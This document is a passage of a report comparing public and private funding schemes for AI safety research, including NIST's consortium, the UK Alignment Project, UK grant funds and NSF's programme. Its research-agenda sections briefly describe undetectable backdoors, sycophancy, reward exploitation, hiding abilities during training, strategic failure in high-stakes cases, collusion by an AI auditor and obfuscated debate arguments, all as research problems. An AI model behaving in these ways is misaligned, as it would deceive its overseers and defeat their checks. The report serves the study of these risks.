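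| Testing and evaluation zero drafts | Early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Capability evaluations |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A toolkit for judging risks and impacts in ARIA | Capability evaluations |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Capability evaluations |
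| BENGAL | Remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks | Red-teaming; safety and security |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Generative AI risk management |
| Chemical and biological security | Sharing new approaches to measurement and evaluation | The consortium's earlier group on the same subject |
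| Task Group 8 | The capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents | Safety and security |

Nearly half of the groups work on how to test AI in general, whereas the original consortium had one group for evaluations. The annotation group shows how detailed this work can be. In ARIA's pilot, people held conversations with AI applications, and annotators then answered set questions, such as whether a reply was informative, relevant and adequate. Users also filled in questionnaires, and NIST combined the answers into an index. The index is only as good as those judgements. If one annotator marks a cautious medical answer as adequate and another marks it as unhelpful, a product's score may depend on who read the conversation. A better annotation toolkit would make such disagreements rarer, or at least show how large they are.

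The zero drafts could have more influence than anything else on the list because they feed into formal standards. A company can ignore a workshop report, but it may have to meet a formal standard when a customer writes it into a contract. The group's description leaves a gap, because a system can satisfy its design requirements and suit its intended use while harming people who never chose to use it. For instance, a program for screening job applicants might process forms exactly as its buyer wants and still reject qualified people for irrelevant reasons. The standards will address this only if the drafters count effects on the applicants as part of the requirements.

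Synthetic content no longer has its own group, but the consortium may still cover the subject. PolicyRisk's automated summary of the May notice lists the authentication of digital content as a focus area, along with healthcare, agriculture, privacy engineering and the monitoring of systems after release. If the summary is accurate, NIST had restored by 2026 part of what it deleted in 2025. The word "misinformation" also reappeared in the description of BENGAL, despite the Action Plan's instruction to remove it from the risk framework. However, BENGAL serves intelligence analysts, so its concern is much narrower than the effect of false content on the public.

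If NIST numbers its task groups in order, the existence of Task Group 8 suggests that it has added at least two since May. Task Group 8 commented on the October 2026 practices for AI incidents, which NIST issued with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST also built on a May workshop that was open to a wider range of AI and cybersecurity organisations.

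This is the best evidence so far that the reorganised consortium can contribute to a finished document. Within about two months of the planned August restart, a task group had commented on guidance about a central problem in AI safety, and NIST had publicly acknowledged its help. But the three agencies wrote the text, and the members only reviewed it. The acknowledgement doesn't show which comments the agencies accepted or whether any member objected to the result.

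### A retreat from safety or a return to measurement

FedScoop saw the new scope as part of a trend away from safety, and much evidence supports that view. NIST removed the word "safety" from the consortium's name and from the skills it sought. It abandoned the content tools for at least a year and took up aims, such as promoting American technology, that have little to do with preventing harm. The statement of purpose in the May 2026 notice refers to techniques that are "proven, scalable, and interoperable", without requiring that they make AI safer.

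The opposing view is that NIST has gone back to what it does best. Its staff have always specialized in measurement, and the consortium's founders described the project as measurement work. At the launch, NIST (2024) quoted its director, Laurie Locascio, on the need to measure the "capabilities", "limitations" and "impacts" of AI. The consortium's first web page referred to building a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". Innovation was also an early theme. Mintz (2024), a law firm, quoted Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying that the president wanted to "set safety standards and protect our innovation ecosystem".

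Both accounts are partly right, because they concern different kinds of safety. Work on fairness and deceptive content has lost ground since 2024, but work on dangerous capabilities has not, judging by the restarted group on chemical and biological security. There is also now a group dedicated to containing agents, which the original consortium lacked. Someone worried mainly about discrimination in hiring would reasonably call this a retreat, while someone worried mainly about agents escaping their operators' control might consider the 2026 list an improvement on the first.

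The argument from measurement is weakest on the promotion of American AI. A good test of a medical chatbot gives the same result wherever the product was made and whether or not the result helps to sell it. NIST can keep its tests neutral while other parts of the government promote the industry. One consortium would find it harder to do both, especially when the companies whose products it promotes also help to design the tests. A developer might argue in good faith for a benchmark on which its own model does well, and a NIST manager with instructions to encourage adoption would have less reason to resist. Nothing public indicates that this has happened, but there are so few records of the task groups' work that an outsider would struggle to notice it.

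## The UK Alignment Project: one grant fund with many backers

In the Alignment Project, the UK institute collects money and computing time from other funders and distributes them to researchers, whereas members of the US consortium cover their own costs. The institute published the rules of its first competition in 2025, so outsiders can follow most of the process from application to award. It is harder to find out how much each backer gives.

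### What the backers give

Backers can contribute cash, cloud computing credits or venture capital. Cash pays for salaries, materials and travel. Credits let researchers run experiments on a company's machines for free. Venture capital goes to start-ups in exchange for a share of the company. Universities and non-profits typically receive grants, while companies may receive investment, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants.

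The announcements of July 2025 and February 2026 give separate amounts for only two of the sixteen backers, Amazon and OpenAI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was also providing computing resources, but gave no figure.

| Backer | Type | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | UK government | July 2025 | Cash, administration and expert advice |
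| UK Research and Innovation; ARIA | UK public research funders | July 2025 | No separate figure |
| Canadian institute; CIFAR | Canadian government; research organisation | July 2025 | Grants to four Canadian researchers |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Australian government | February 2026 | No separate figure |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | July 2025 | Up to £5m in computing credits |
| Anthropic | Company | July 2025 | Computing resources |
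| OpenAI | Company | February 2026 | £5.6m in cash |
| Microsoft | Company | February 2026 | No separate figure |
| Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures | Philanthropic funders | July 2025 | No separate figure |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic funder | February 2026 | No separate figure |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic organisation | February 2026 | Help with administering OpenAI's grant |
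| Safe AI Fund | Investor | July 2025 | Probably venture capital |
| Sympatico Ventures | Investor | February 2026 | Probably venture capital |

The fund opened with ten backers and just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, announced six more backers and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the new total. Microsoft and the other newcomers presumably supplied much of the remaining £6.4 million, though earlier backers may have added to their contributions. It is unclear whether the total includes Amazon's computing credits. This matters because £5 million of computing time at list price probably costs Amazon much less than that to provide.

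OpenAI joined after the institute had collected and reviewed the proposals. In OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company described its grant as a way to pay for more of the projects that had already passed review, and said that it did not influence the selection process. (Whether company backers shape the research in other ways is a question for a later section.)

Each backer may also score proposals by its own criteria and issue its own grant terms, and only some accept applications from companies. For example, Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced that its researchers Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang were among four Canadians chosen under the Alignment Project, and that their funding came from the research programme CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a common fund and partly a shared application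 process, in which a researcher applies once and the organisers find a backer able to pay.

### From application to award

The institute opened applications on 30 July 2025 and closed them six weeks later. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply through a university, non-profit or company if the organisation passed checks on its finances, legal registration and risk of fraud. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, so most doctoral students could not lead a project, although they could join one. The institute offered to pair independent researchers with a host that could manage the money for them. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the backers would consider larger requests.

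UK subsidy law could also bar a company from another grant if it had already received more than £315,000 in certain small public grants over three financial years. That ceiling is well below the fund's £1 million maximum, which helps explain why the organisers offered companies venture investment.

Applicants began with a short form. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant publications or other outputs. Reviewers judged the forms on five criteria, which UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out in detail:

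- **Relevance:** does the project address risks from misaligned AI?
- **Feasibility:** can the team finish it with the time and money requested?
- **Innovation:** does it go beyond a small improvement on existing work?
- **Actionability:** will it produce something that developers, policymakers or other researchers can use?
- **Capacity:** does the team have the skills and record to deliver it?

A proposal had to meet all five criteria, so an elegant proof could fail on actionability if it had no foreseeable use, and a useful set of tests could fail on innovation if it was routine.

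The institute's "research sponsors", experts whom it assigns to projects, did the first quality review. Results were due on 17 September, one week after the application deadline, according to the published schedule. There were more than 800 applications with up to 1,200 words of argument each, which could total almost a million words. The sponsors could have started on early applications, and the schedule may have slipped, but they can't have spent long on most applications.

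Each of the 101 shortlisted teams then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve its research plan and budget. The sponsor might narrow an overambitious question, for example, or point out that an experiment needed more computing power than the team had requested. Sponsors took no part in the final assessment, because the institute did not want them to argue for proposals they had helped to write. A separate panel of expert reviewers made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions.

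The separation protected the last step from favouritism, but the sponsors had already made most of the decisions by then. About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, before the independent panel saw them. If an idea did not appeal to the institute's staff, there was little chance that anyone else would review it. Applicants rejected at that stage received no individual feedback.

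The project has a seven-member advisory board. UK AISI says the board's members "guide the direction and research focus", but the selection process, as UK AISI describes it, does not give them a vote on awards. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The others are Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, the complexity theorist Andrea Lincoln, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research.

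Some advisers have interests in the fund's decisions. Bengio's LawZero won a grant, and months before OpenAI became a backer, Transformer noted that Kolter was on the company's board. Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a small field. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but its published guidance does not explain what a conflicted adviser or reviewer has to do.

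### What a grant requires

A winning team signs an agreement with one or more of the funders. The institute does not usually negotiate its own terms. It pays monthly in arrears, as it does under its Challenge Fund, but may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. A small charity may struggle to cover a month's salaries while it waits to be paid, though a large university can do so easily. The grant covers all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration. The team usually has a monthly call with its sponsor and submits a final report, which the institute checks against the agreed outcomes.

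The grant recipient owns any invention, and the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence that it may pass on to others. If a recipient devised a better way to detect deception, the institute could in principle let several AI developers use it without negotiating a fee. That would help the method spread, but it would also reduce what a start-up could earn from the work.

Publication rules vary by project and funding source. The institute told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results, and warned that investment-backed projects might involve commercially sensitive information. Unlike members of the US consortium, a university team does not have to let a joint publication come first, but it could not tell from the call for proposals exactly what restrictions it would have to accept.

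### Success rate and average award

The institute says the first round's applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the UK government says the winning projects came from eight countries. Without knowing how many people applied from each country, we cannot tell whether the drop reflects the reviewers' preferences or where most of the applicants worked.

The project made 60 awards from at least 800 applications, according to the institute, a success rate of slightly under 7.5%. About 13% of applicants reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant. Applicants filled in a short form first, and only shortlisted teams had to prepare a full plan and budget. This is sensible because it spares hundreds of unsuccessful teams the most laborious part of the work.

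Dividing £27 million by 60 projects gives an average award of £450,000. This figure is approximate, partly because the AI Security Institute called the £27 million "available" in February 2026 but later wrote that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. If the total includes all £5 million of Amazon's credits, the average without them is about £367,000. Awards also varied widely, with the largest ordinary grant 20 times the smallest.

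The backers who joined late made many more awards possible. At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the success rate would have been close to 4%. OpenAI's contribution alone would cover about 12 projects.

### The research agenda

The institute wants to know how people can stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it attempts them, and how developers can build systems that do not attempt them. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) collects posts on eleven research areas. Five are mainly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The rest are reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, methods for training and questioning a model after its initial training, and AI control.

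Most of the areas touch on scalable oversight, the problem of how to reward a system for good work when the work is too difficult for people to judge. Suppose an AI system writes a 10,000-line program and declares it safe. Its user cannot read every line. In a method called debate, a second system looks for faults and the two argue before a human judge. The second system wins by pointing to a specific faulty line, which the judge can check without understanding the whole program. The researchers hope that lies will be harder to defend than the truth.

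Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, can show when that hope is justified. One known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many small steps that its opponent, who knows the conclusion is wrong, cannot find the bad step. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks researchers to improve prover-estimator debate, a newer method that aims to avoid this problem. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true. The method's inventors have proved that the prover's claims will mostly be correct once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither system can do better by changing its strategy.

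The proof depends on demanding assumptions. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, which is a problem if the prover is already the most powerful system available. The argument must also rest on several independent pieces of evidence. Three independent sources that are each misleading 10% of the time will all be misleading together only 0.1% of the time, but if all three draw on the same faulty database, the figure is still 10%. The institute wants theorists to relax these assumptions or prove that they can't be relaxed.

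Even a successful proof would leave some errors. The guarantees typically cover all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.001, a system that makes a million decisions gets about 1,000 wrong. Those errors might be tolerable if they were scattered at random. But the institute's own agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable system could control which cases it fails on. It could then behave perfectly in routine work and fail only when the stakes were high.

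A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. *Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography* cites work from 2022 in which Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that are undetectable as long as a well-known mathematical problem is hard to solve. Their method needed a network with an unusual structure, and the institute asks whether a more general method exists. If it does, examining a finished model could not guarantee that it is free of backdoors, and developers would have to rely more on controlling how they train it.

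Learning theorists study how that training shapes behaviour. A finite set of examples never fully determines what a model learns. An assistant that raters reward for good answers might learn to be accurate or to say what they like to hear, and the two look the same whenever the raters prefer the truth. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks which choices of data, model design and training method favour one result over the other, and whether developers could detect training going wrong early enough to intervene.

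Other areas approach the same problem through different disciplines. Economists can treat AI systems as strategic agents and look for incentives that lead them to behave well. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* covers systems that exploit their reward or hide their abilities during training to avoid unwanted changes. Cognitive scientists can study the systematic mistakes of human judges, which a debating system might learn to exploit. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* aims to turn such concerns into tasks that researchers can measure.

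### Three projects from the first round

The institute chose three projects to illustrate its portfolio. They come from a non-profit, a group of economists and a pair of Stanford scientists.

LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system intended to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Part of the project concerns training data. A typical language model learns to imitate text from the web, including text by people who are lying or mistaken. LawZero's system tracks where a statement came from and how trustworthy the source is. From a forum post claiming that garlic cures malaria, it should learn only that someone made the claim.

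The other part divides reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. The method's main weakness is that a model's written reasoning may be plausible but differ from the computation behind its answer, so the researchers will need to test whether the conversation determines the result.

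Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design and information design, branches of economics that study how rules, and control over who has what information, affect the behaviour of self-interested people. Auction rules that encourage honest bids are one example. The team is modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. An assistant that adapts closely may be more useful, but may also learn that its user enjoys flattery.

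They are also studying "memory design", which uses developers' ability to make an AI system forget. Suppose a company uses an AI auditor to check the same supplier every month. An auditor that remembers past audits can notice suspicious patterns, but it can also collude with the supplier by trading favours over time. Wiping its memory after every audit would prevent this, but the auditor would no longer notice the patterns. Economic theory is well suited to working out how much the auditor should remember. Its answers depend on whether AI systems respond to incentives as the theory assumes, which experiments would have to establish.

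Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. Training resembles a ball rolling through a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. With today's optimisers, the ball slows and settles in a valley that researchers find hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and continues to move. Its position follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely training is to end in different regions.

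The Stanford team will test the method at a larger scale and see whether changing one component of a language model makes it train faster. The next question, and the one that matters for alignment, is whether they can use this predictability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Success on the engineering would not settle this, because knowing the odds of reaching each valley helps only if someone can also tell which valleys contain well-behaved models.

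### Results so far and the missing second round

It is too early to judge the fund by its results. The institute announced the awards in February 2026 and recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects, so a one-year project that began at the announcement would finish in February 2027. The institute's accounts of the three projects above describe methods and plans, but no findings yet. Grantees may publish before their projects end, and may deliver code, experiments or prototypes as well as papers.

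The fund will be only partly responsible for some of the work its grantees publish. De Luca and Silverstein had already developed their optimiser, so a future paper on it will owe something to earlier support. LawZero also has the C$300 million grant from Canada and Germany, and an award of £1 million would be less than 1% of that. The fund's effect will be easier to see in the work of people who would not otherwise have studied alignment, such as economists or complexity theorists.

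In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK government said that the second round would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated the date. But by August, the institute had posted a notice on the project's main page saying that applications were closed, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, and that researchers should look out for its other academic grants.

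The notice gives no reason for the change. The money may have run out, since the same page describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round, so a second would need new contributions. The institute may also have wanted to see some results first, or have lacked the staff to supervise 60 projects while choosing more. The change was hard on unsuccessful applicants, because the institute had advised them to revise their proposals and try again in a future round.

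### The case for pooling and its costs

The fund's most obvious advantage is its size. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, three times as much, though grantees may spend it over two years. The fund looks smaller in other comparisons. A short post from 2025, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, said that the initial £15 million did not seem huge, and Transformer noted that ARIA had put £59 million into Safeguarded AI alone.

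Pooling also makes it easy to add a funder. OpenAI could support about a dozen more projects without writing a call, recruiting reviewers or checking applicants' accounts, because the institute had already done that work. Smaller backers gain even more, because a foundation with £500,000 to give might otherwise spend a substantial part of it finding one good project.

Applicants also save effort by applying to one fund. If the short form takes three working days, 800 teams spend 2,400 days on it, or more than ten years of one person's working time. Applying to five funders with different forms could take several times as long. Companies save less because individual backers may impose extra checks and terms on them.

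The best evidence for the fund is the range of people it attracted. Its 60 projects cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. In August 2025, Irving told users of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, that a central aim was to bring more theorists into safety research, including people with no experience of it (*UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, 2025). The institute also invited researchers to a three-day conference in London that October. A company paying for research into its own products would have less reason to recruit so widely.

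However, the fund gives one organisation's ideas a great deal of weight. The institute's staff wrote most of the agenda, screened the applications and helped the shortlisted teams revise them. Irving, its chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute's researchers acknowledge that many of their alignment questions focus on scalable oversight and debate because they and their collaborators have worked on those subjects. They invited proposals outside the agenda and said they had deliberately chosen areas that other safety researchers underrate. But if they are wrong about which ideas are promising, the same mistake could affect every stage of the competition.

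If four funders each have a 70% chance of rejecting a sound but unusual proposal and judge it independently, the chance that all four reject it is about 24% (0.7⁴). A single shared decision would leave the chance of rejection at 70%. Real funders often consult the same experts, so separate competitions would be less independent than this. The rule that lets each backer apply its own criteria could preserve some variety, but only among shortlisted proposals.

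Short grants are a more practical problem. Although most projects could last up to two years, the institute recommended only four to six months for those it funded directly. Applicants complained at the institute's webinar that a university can take that long to hire a researcher. The institute replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetables or ask for a later start. It also accepted doctoral students on projects but would not pay for a full four-year doctorate. These limits fit experiments on existing models much better than open problems in complexity theory, where six months may produce nothing publishable. They are also poorly suited to the project's goals of developing new mathematics and attracting people who must first learn the subject.

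Annual government budgets may explain the limit. Under the original schedule, a project could have started at the beginning of December 2025, four months before the end of the UK financial year. Charities and companies can commit money for longer, so their involvement could have eased this constraint for some teams.

Their involvement also makes the fund harder to sustain. OpenAI announced one grant for one round and did not promise another. Researchers who leave another field to work on alignment need some confidence that money will be available when their first grant ends. As of August 2026, the institute could offer them only the prospect of other grant schemes, whose terms it had not yet announced.

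## Grants shared with research councils and foundations

A grant competition can work with far fewer backers than the Alignment Project has. A government body and one or two partners only need to agree on who supplies the money, who organises the reviews and who picks the winners. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, made such an agreement with two charitable funders. NSF organised the reviews and picked the winners, and its partners could only observe. The UK institute made an agreement in 2024 with two of Britain's public research funders, which organised the reviews while the institute made the final choice.

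### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The UK institute opened its first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, on 15 October 2024. In *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the government listed deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks among the risks it wanted researchers to study. Systemic safety means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, rather than changing the models themselves. For example, it includes making sure that a hospital notices when a medical chatbot invents a drug dose, whereas making the chatbot less likely to invent one is model safety.

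The AI Safety Institute's partners were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the institute's set of answers for applicants, explains that the institute set the objectives and the two funders would administer peer review and the awards. This division was sensible because the institute had never run a competition, while the funders already had reviewers, standard terms and a payment system.

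More than 300 organisations and teams applied. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82, which were then assessed by an expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group. The institute then chose 20 projects. The success rate of under 7% was close to the Alignment Project's, but here outside reviewers made the first cut instead of the institute's staff. Only about a quarter of the shortlisted teams won, but all 82 had to supply a detailed budget by 9 January, after being told in mid-December that they had been shortlisted.

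The institute also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. A lottery makes sense when reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but cannot reliably rank the good ones, because a half-point difference in score may only reflect which reviewers read the proposal. The institute didn't mention a lottery when it announced the results, so it may not have needed one.

The winning projects covered a wide range of subjects. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham proposed ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, much as other industries do after accidents. The company Newton's Tree worked on overseeing language models in clinics. Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London concerned the workplace, and the institute's summary of the portfolio includes AI risk training for union workers. Other teams studied whether AI can work out where someone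 took a photograph, whether agents in games learn to collude, and whether false content during a security incident could lead to public disorder. A few projects, such as one at Oxford on agents that operate a computer, were closer to model safety.

Every project needed a leader based in the UK, and at most 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Grantees own what they invent, but they must make reasonable efforts to publish their findings and must release software under an open-source licence unless the funders agree otherwise. They also report every quarter against financial and other measures, attend the institute's workshops and write a final report.

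The institute ruled out grant extensions except in exceptional circumstances under equality law, and grantees had to report any departure of more than 5% from the year's planned spending. On a £200,000 grant, that threshold is £10,000. If a researcher who costs £80,000 a year started two months late, the team would have about £13,000 unspent and would have to report it. These strict terms don't suit exploratory research well, because a team can't know in advance which experiment it will have to repeat.

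### The missing second phase

The AI Safety Institute had presented these awards as a first phase. In *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, it promised about 20 exploratory grants, followed by an invitation to bid for "more substantial proposals". It later told applicants that it would judge the first phase partly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the initial budget at £4 million, rising to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed.

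The second phase does not seem to have taken place, at least under that name. On its grants page, the AI Security Institute described the scheme as closed, with 20 projects under way, and did not mention another phase. The unspent £4.5 million may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which the institute launched in March 2025 with a similar budget. If so, the institute did not wait for the evidence it had planned to use, because the projects can hardly have produced results by then. It announced the systemic awards under its new name, which it adopted only in February 2025.

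The Challenge Fund also limited grants to £200,000. A team with a successful pilot could apply for another grant of the same size, but not for the larger one the institute had suggested would follow. The Alignment Project offered up to £1 million, but only for work on the models themselves, so it would not help researchers who had just spent a year working on AI in courtrooms or hospitals.

### The Challenge Fund

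The institute ran the Challenge Fund without a research council. It wrote the call, organised the selection and supervised the projects itself. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gave the budget as £5 million, and grants started at £50,000. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas:

- safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model
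- control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it tries to cause harm
- alignment
- societal resilience, the closest of the four to the earlier grants

The institute would also consider other subjects. It opened the fund to universities and non-profits in any country, whereas the systemic grants had admitted companies but required a British leader. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* required applicants to show that their research would not happen without the money. This condition is reasonable for a public grant but hard to verify, since any applicant can truthfully say that it has no other funder yet.

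Under the terms published around the launch of the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, applying for a grant that might be worth £50,000 could take 28 to 30 weeks. An applicant could wait 12 weeks to hear about a short expression of interest, spend four to six weeks developing a full application with one of the institute's research sponsors, and then wait another 12 weeks for the decision. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported that the institute would decide within 12 weeks of submission, which covers only part of this time.

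The original payment terms were also hard on small organisations. The institute planned to pay after the project had ended and the institute had approved a final evaluation report, with earlier part payments only in some cases. A charity would have had to cover a year's salaries from its own funds. The institute later paid monthly in arrears, which reduced the problem considerably.

In July 2025 the government advertised the fund on its procurement website with the same grant limits. The notice marked the opportunity as unsuitable for voluntary and community organisations and social enterprises (Contracts Finder, 2025). This contradicts the fund's rules on non-profits and was probably a mistake on the form, but it may have put off a few eligible applicants.

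The institute named all 20 winners of the systemic grants, but its grants page lists none for the Challenge Fund, so it is difficult to say what the fund paid for. The fund's budget would cover 25 projects at the maximum grant and 100 at the minimum. Grantees had to provide progress updates and attend regular meetings with the institute, which suggested that it might use their work in its own tests of AI models. If it has, some of the results may never be published.

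### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF announced its programme in February 2023, with $20 million for two rounds of grants. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers, which is probably the whole private share. If so, taxpayers supplied about three-quarters of the money.

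The private quarter of the funding may have mattered more than its size suggests. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the call, described a year of negotiation and called Open Philanthropy's support essential. One reader pointed out that the $20 million was comparable to the world's spending on AI safety in 2020, estimated at $10 million to $50 million. NSF might have funded some of the same research anyway, so nobody knows how much of its $15 million was new money for the field.

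The foundations' funding gave them very little control. Under the rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF managed the reviews and made the awards. Three to ten outside experts usually read each proposal. The foundations could observe, read the reviews without the reviewers' names, and see information from grantees' reports. Their employees could not join a proposal even as unpaid collaborators.

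NSF's partners had more opportunity to influence the call, which carried their logos beside NSF's. Its technical demands were unusually specific. Each proposal had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the complete system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and describe how to measure the extent to which the system achieved it. A team working on self-driving cars might propose to show that, on a dry road in daylight, a car stops for any pedestrian visible to it from 30 metres, with a stated margin of error. The team would then have to test that claim in simulations and prototypes. Larger projects also had to include an experiment on a real system. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section.

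NSF excluded research that made systems safer mainly by making them more accurate, presumably to stop applicants from relabelling ordinary machine learning as safety work. A commenter on the forum post thought the wording ruled out fixing plain incompetence but still allowed work that made a model more aware of its situation, or tools more useful for building powerful AI than for making it safe. Another reader asked why applicants had to be in the United States. Neither funder answered in the discussion. The location rule is normal for NSF, but it shut out researchers in Britain and Canada, where much of the small field worked.

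### What NSF paid for

NSF made 11 awards in the first round, two more than it had planned, for a total of $10.9 million. More than half concerned robots, vehicles or power systems. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then use them to improve it. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with the University of Illinois, were explicitly about generative AI. The second round included an $800,000 project at Illinois on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections and can help to detect financial fraud. The project addresses two hazards, errors in the training data and fraudsters who change their behaviour after training (Adams, 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*).

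Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) found in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, an account of a meeting of grantees and other researchers, that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language to fill the gap. The grants' technical demands probably shaped the selection of grantees. An engineer can define a safe state for a drone, such as not hitting the ceiling, and then try to prove that the drone stays within it, but nobody has an equally precise definition for a chatbot.

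These engineers had worked on safety for decades, so accusing them of rebranding would be unfair. But few of the funded projects addressed systems that "competently" pursue unintended objectives, which NSF had also listed among the failures it wanted to prevent.

Grantees had some freedom to interpret the requirements. NSF wanted "end-to-end" safety, which most people would take to mean a guarantee for the whole system. In *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania said his team took the phrase to mean the whole process of designing and using a system. Their four-legged robot would train for foreseeable problems, meet unforeseen ones in the field, and send back data for the next design. Slipping on a patch of oil would teach it more than hours of walking on flat ground. The approach is useful but accepts some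 failures. Matni said he was "okay with losing a few robots", which would not be acceptable for cars with passengers.

NSF excluded work on defending AI systems against attackers, possibly because DARPA's GARD programme already funded it. That exclusion soon looked dated, as one of the four discussion groups at the February 2025 workshop covered attacks and defences, mainly for language models and agents. Alur and colleagues described mathematical limits on a network's behaviour as an attractive defence but hard to achieve for large language models. This difficulty is a significant problem for the programme because NSF had asked for rigorous evidence about state-of-the-art systems.

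The workshop report is mostly a research agenda, so it contains little about what the grants achieved. Grantees file annual reports with NSF and must submit a public summary within 120 days of a grant ending. CPS-VO, an online hub for this research community, lists September 2027 as the end date of one second-round project, on testing autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. Its public summary is therefore not due until January 2028.

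NSF's programme page lists *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* as archived and mentions no third round or successor. The workshop participants argued for more public money, saying that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to profit from. The participants would themselves benefit from such funding.

### Cost and speed

| | Systemic grants | Challenge Fund | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
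|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice | UK institute | UK institute | NSF |
| Budget | £4m in the first phase | £5m | $20m over two rounds |
| Awards | 20 | None listed on the grants page | 11 in the first round |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Up to $1.5m; first-round average about $990,000 |
| Length | About a year | Varies | Up to three or four years |
| Time to award | At least four months from the call | 28 to 30 weeks planned from application to decision | Under ten months from the first call |

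The NSF grants look about four times as large as the British ones, mostly because they run for longer. An $800,000 grant over three years comes to about $267,000 a year, or roughly £200,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its Alignment Project contribution. A systemic grant could pay that much for its single year. The largest NSF grants, at $1.5 million over four years, were worth about £280,000 a year.

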